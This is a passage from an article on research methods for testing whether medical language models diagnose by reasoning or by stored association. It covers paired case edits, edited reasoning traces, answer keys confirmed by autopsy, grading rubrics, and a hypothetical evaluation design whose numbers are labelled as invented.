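| Unseen cases | Accuracy drops, mostly on unusual combinations of findings | Accuracy holds, with or without a trace | Accuracy holds, but drops if the model must answer without a trace |
| Paired cases that differ in one decisive finding | The diagnosis usually stays the same | The diagnosis changes, even if the trace omits the finding | The diagnosis changes, and the trace uses the finding |
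| Same evidence in a new order | The diagnosis may change if the text now resembles a different case | The final diagnosis mostly stays the same | The final diagnosis mostly stays the same, unless an early mistake in the trace carries over |
| Trace edited to contain a false finding | Little effect | Little effect | The diagnosis follows the false finding |
| Suppressed internal representation of an intermediate idea | Little effect | The answer changes to fit another explanation | Large effect while the model writes the trace, little afterwards |

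The last test would suppress an idea like "infection inside the skull", because suppressing "brain abscess" itself would probably stop any model from giving that answer, however the model had reached it.

No single test separates all three explanations. Paired cases help distinguish stored association from reasoning, and edited traces help show where the reasoning happens. Changing the order of the evidence is less useful, because the result would be nearly the same for both kinds of reasoning.

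There is also no sharp boundary between stored association and reasoning. A model that has memorised a link between fever and abscess can pass a pair of cases that differ only in the fever. Pairs are therefore most useful when they combine findings that seldom appear together in medical text.

A model may also use different methods for different types of case. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), physicians wrote the reasoning that leads to the diagnosis in each of 180 vignettes. The vignettes include 57 cases of simple recognition, 37 of hypothesis testing and 55 of forward chaining, in which a doctor works step by step from results to a diagnosis. Reporting results separately for each group could show whether a model needs its reasoning trace for forward chaining but not for recognition.

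High accuracy on ordinary vignettes fits all three explanations. Even a purely associative method can match a typical doctor's score. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) compared 44 doctors with two diagnostic algorithms, neither of them a language model. One algorithm ranked diseases by how strongly they were associated with the patient's symptoms, and it did about as well as the average doctor. The other used the same disease model to look for the causes of the symptoms, and it placed in the top 25% of doctors.

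### Fair pairs and control edits

The two cases in a good pair differ as little as possible. In one *MedEinst* pair by Chen and colleagues, the cases share a long list of symptoms and differ in one item of the patient's history, which is a collapsed lung in the first case and a clot in a deep vein in the second. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the symptoms in the second case presumably suggest a clot there instead of another collapsed lung.

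*MamaBench* (2026) contains 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. It defines diagnostic fixation as diagnosing the original case correctly, then repeating that diagnosis after a new finding has made it wrong. Other wrong answers don't count as fixation. If the correct diagnosis changes from abscess to migraine and a model answers "cluster headache", it has responded to the change but drawn the wrong conclusion. A model that still answers "abscess" may not have used the new finding at all.

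Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) use the same pairs in *MamaReason*, but their bias trap rate counts both mistakes together. They also note that a pair can change several observations, which makes it harder to tell which one a model responded to.

Each decisive edit needs a matched control edit. Lowering the woman's temperature to normal should change the diagnosis, while raising it from 38.7 °C to 38.9 °C should not. Both edits alter the same number, so if a model changes its diagnosis equally often after each, it isn't responding to what the temperature means.

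Without such controls, evaluators can mistake the effect of a change in wording for a failure of reasoning. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models were less accurate when researchers retold cases in the patient's voice, even though they had checked that the retellings preserved the facts. A language model that writes decisive edits may also change a case's tone as well as the finding.

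An evaluator who reorders the evidence in a case should change the order in which findings are presented but keep their dates, because the order of events can matter clinically. For example, a fever before an operation means something different from a fever after it.

*ASCENT* (2026) describes a related test on 75 cases of staged diagnosis. The researchers made the most recent diagnostic impression too broad, too specific or irrelevant, or swapped the impressions from two consecutive steps. These changes alter earlier conclusions but not the findings, so the test is closer to editing a trace than to reordering evidence. One measure, the share of cases in which the model still produced at least one correct impression, is lenient because a model could mention abscess once yet settle on migraine.

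### Answer keys that don't come from the doctor

When a doctor wrote the reference diagnosis, a model scores well by agreeing with that doctor. A test that aims to detect imitation therefore needs a better source for its answers, such as a biopsy, a genetic result, an autopsy or the later course of the illness.

Autopsies show that the difference between a doctor's diagnosis and the patient's actual disease can be large. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, a South African study, reports major discrepancies in 19.1% of cases, or 51 of its 267 records. At that rate, a model that copied every doctor's diagnosis would agree with the autopsy in only about 81% of cases. In 45 of the 51 records, an earlier correct diagnosis would have changed treatment and might have improved survival. *Clinico-pathological discrepancies in the diagnosis of causes of death in adults*, a study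 from Mozambique, gives the example of a pulmonary infarction, in which part of the lung dies for lack of blood, that doctors treated as pneumonia.

Even an autopsy isn't fully independent of the treating doctor's diagnosis. In *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients*, pathologists received the suspected cause of death beforehand and could read the hospital record. *Evaluation of the discrepancy between clinical diagnostic hypotheses and anatomopathological diagnoses* (Zerbini, Singer and Leyton, 2019) compared 465 autopsy reports with forms that the treating doctors had completed before the autopsies. The autopsy findings therefore couldn't influence the doctors' diagnoses, but those diagnoses could still influence the pathologists.

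Autopsied patients are also unrepresentative. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* describes a decline in autopsies, and doctors may be more likely to request one when a death puzzles them. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients who die, and that 30 of those 100 are autopsied, along with 45 of the other 900. Doctors would have misdiagnosed 40% of the autopsied patients, compared with 10% of all the patients who died. A model that always suspected something unusual might do well on a test based on these autopsies and badly on ordinary patients, most of whom survive.

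Other standards select patients in their own ways:

- A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but doctors mostly take biopsies of lumps that already look suspicious.
- A genetic result can be decisive if the variant is known to cause the disease. Patients who get the test have usually seen a specialist who suspected an inherited condition.
- The later course covers more people, including those who recover, but treatment can obscure it. If the woman with the headache receives both antibiotics and a migraine drug and gets better, her recovery doesn't show which diagnosis was right.

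Testing every eligible patient in a given period avoids choosing only the interesting cases. Ishida, Gonoi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Large Language Model*, did this with 150 consecutive hospital deaths in which patients had both an autopsy and a CT scan after death. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, the clinical history, the radiologists' reports of the scans, or both, and asked it for the causes of death. Only the test with the history alone resembles diagnosis during life, because the scans were taken after death.

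Paired cases are also harder to verify. An autopsy may confirm the original diagnosis, but the edited case has no real patient to examine. Researchers can ask several physicians to agree on the edited diagnosis before any model answers, though the answer key then depends partly on human judgement again. They could also include pairs of real patients with very similar symptoms but different confirmed diagnoses. Those pairs would differ in more than one finding, but each patient's diagnosis would be independently confirmed.

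### Scoring the written reasoning

A better answer key still says nothing about the steps. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the instruments that score them. They divide clinical reasoning into six parts:

- summarising the patient's problem
- combining evidence over time
- responding to changed facts
- choosing among diagnoses and treatments
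- expressing the right amount of uncertainty
- giving reasons that reflect how the answer came about.

They found no instrument that covers all six. Existing tools are best at scoring the summary and the choice of diagnosis or treatment, and worst at scoring whether the reasons are faithful. Jiang and colleagues argue that a checklist can't fix this, because graders can check what a response states, but finding out why the model stated it requires an intervention.

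The gap is somewhat smaller than their review suggests. They identify only one clinical experiment of this kind, by Afolabi and colleagues, and describe it as removing reasoning steps, though it blanked out phrases in the question. By August 2026, Xu and colleagues, Basu and Chakraborty, and Bhowal and Mahanta had edited the reasoning traces directly.

Rubrics are also useful only if graders agree. IDEA, a tool for scoring medical students' admission notes, had intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. A revised version reached 0.84. Those figures come from notes that people wrote, and graders may agree more or less about a model's answers.

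Raw percentages can exaggerate agreement between graders. If two graders each tick "mentions the fever" for a random 90% of responses, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 language models acting as graders, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

An average over a checklist can also hide serious omissions. The same review describes five difficult scenarios in which models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of the most safety-critical ones. Models might show this pattern because they have learned what medical answers usually contain, or because the critical decisions are harder for them.

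The rubric that Jiang and colleagues proposed in September 2026 scores responses from 1 to 5 in seven areas, including diagnosis, timing, uncertainty and safety. Graders judge each response only on the evidence available at that point. When important new evidence arrives, a response that ignores it gets 1, one that greatly overreacts or underreacts gets 2, and one that revises its diagnoses by the right amount gets 5. A separate flag marks dangerous errors, so good writing elsewhere can't offset them. The researchers haven't yet tested whether graders agree.

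Agha and colleagues plan to test agreement thoroughly. Their instrument, REACT-AI, has 13 items that cover gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient and reflecting on one's own thinking. Two trained clinicians will score each response from 1 to 3 on every item, without knowing whether it came from a model, a student or an expert. The experts who answer the cases won't have seen the rubric, so they can't add remarks about uncertainty just to earn points.

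A language model will take over the grading of an item only if its agreement with the clinicians reaches a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.60. That may be hard to reach, since human raters reached only 0.56 with the original instrument. The team also dropped two of its seven cases because the case writers couldn't all agree on an ideal answer. The remaining five have a clear standard, but dropping the other two removes some of the ambiguity that clinicians have to reason through. Like Jiang and colleagues, the team claims to score only the written reasoning.

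### Covering the expert's steps

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions, each with reasoning steps that physicians wrote. A model's score on a question is the share of those steps that its explanation supports, so an explanation that supports three of four steps scores 0.75.

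When GPT-4o-mini graded explanations against the physicians' steps, its scores correlated with expert scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model's explanations it graded. Without those steps, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27. A model evidently needs a good reference to grade explanations well.

Experts gave MedGemma 27B the highest reasoning score, 0.759, but it answered 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning but answered 69.2% correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning, since a model can answer wrongly after partly sound reasoning or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

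However, the scoring could explain part of the gap. A response that covered all the expert's steps, added a false one and chose the wrong diagnosis would lose no points for the false step. The program that extracted the final answers from the text may also have misread some. The expert graders knew the correct answer, which could have made it easier to find the expected steps in a vague explanation. MedThink-Bench therefore measures how much of an expert's argument appears in the text but doesn't test whether the model used it.

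### Reasoning that stops before the answer

A model can also reach a diagnosis but fail to state it. Adewuyi and colleagues gave versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B the 434 *MamaBench* cases and allowed up to 3,000 tokens for thinking and answering. The version with reinforcement learning failed to give a usable answer in 94 cases, nearly always because it reached the token limit. A program then prompted it to finish.

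In 75 of those 94 cases, the unfinished trace already contained an explicit choice, such as "Let's stick with vasa previa" (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). The model's final answer matched that choice in 67 of them. But the extra text sometimes changed the diagnosis. In one case the model had first chosen a form of childhood arthritis, then correctly answered osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

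How evaluators treat these failures can reverse a conclusion about whether thinking helps:

| How the model answered | Pairs with both diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Directly, without a trace | 53.5% |
| With a trace, counting unfinished answers as wrong | 45.2% |
| With a trace, after asking the model to finish | 63.6% |

Adewuyi and colleagues examine the trace's contents and don't claim that the trace produced the answer. Clinicians also reviewed 35 selected cases, but they could see the automatic verdicts and still agreed little on several of the qualities they rated.

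### A worked design

The following design puts these pieces together. All its numbers are invented.

1. Researchers collect 200 recent, unpublished cases in which a biopsy, culture, genetic test or autopsy confirmed the diagnosis. They remove the clinicians' conclusions and orders.
2. They write a decisive edit and a matched control edit of each case. Five physicians must independently agree on the new diagnosis, or the researchers replace the case.
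3. The model answers every version in a new conversation, once with a trace and once without.
4. The researchers put a false finding into the model's trace. As a control, they harmlessly reword a sentence in the same place.
5. Sixty physicians each read 20 cases, with the same text and reference material as the model. Nobody sees two versions of one case, so each version gets two readings.
6. Graders score the written reasons without knowing the confirmed diagnosis or who wrote them. Other people mark the diagnoses.

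Separate graders are necessary because a known diagnosis can affect the reasoning score, as it did for Bassett and colleagues, whose score depended on matching the panel's explanation. Three models might then produce these results:

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on original cases | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Correct after control edits | 79% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
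| Correct after decisive edits | 22% | 76% | 75% | 70% |
| Correct after decisive edits, without a trace | 21% | 75% | 38% | – |
| Answer followed a false finding in the trace | 6% | 8% | 71% | – |
| Answer changed after harmless rewording of the trace | 4% | 4% | 5% | – |
| Score for written reasons, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

With 200 cases, each percentage for a model has a margin of error of at most about 7 points, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Model A rarely finds the new diagnosis, which suggests that it relies on stored association. Removing or falsifying Model B's trace makes little difference, which suggests that it reasons inside the network. Model C's results suggest that its reasoning is carried by the trace. The graders gave all three models similar scores.

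The physicians' score of 70% shows that doctors can solve the edited cases from the text. If the physicians had also scored about 22%, the researchers should have suspected a flaw in their edits or answer key.

Model B's results could still come from stored association, because it might have learned a separate link for each common set of findings. The researchers could check this by looking at the cases with unusual combinations of findings. If Model B got only 30% of those right after decisive edits while physicians got 65%, stored association would become much more likely. If it stayed near 76%, reasoning inside the network would be the better explanation.

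A fourth model might get 76% of the decisive edits right with a trace and 75% without one, yet follow a false finding inserted into its trace 70% of the time. It can evidently reach the diagnosis without writing steps, but it also relies on altered steps when they are present. Its ordinary answers could still come from reasoning with or without the written steps.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could let this model write its trace, then suppress its internal representation of "infection" where the network processes the original case, leaving the trace unchanged. As a control, they would suppress an unrelated representation by the same amount. If only the first change altered the diagnosis, the answer would depend at least partly on reasoning outside the trace. If neither did, the test would be inconclusive, because the answer might come from the trace or another part of the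 network might have compensated. For a closed commercial model, usually only the developer could run this test.
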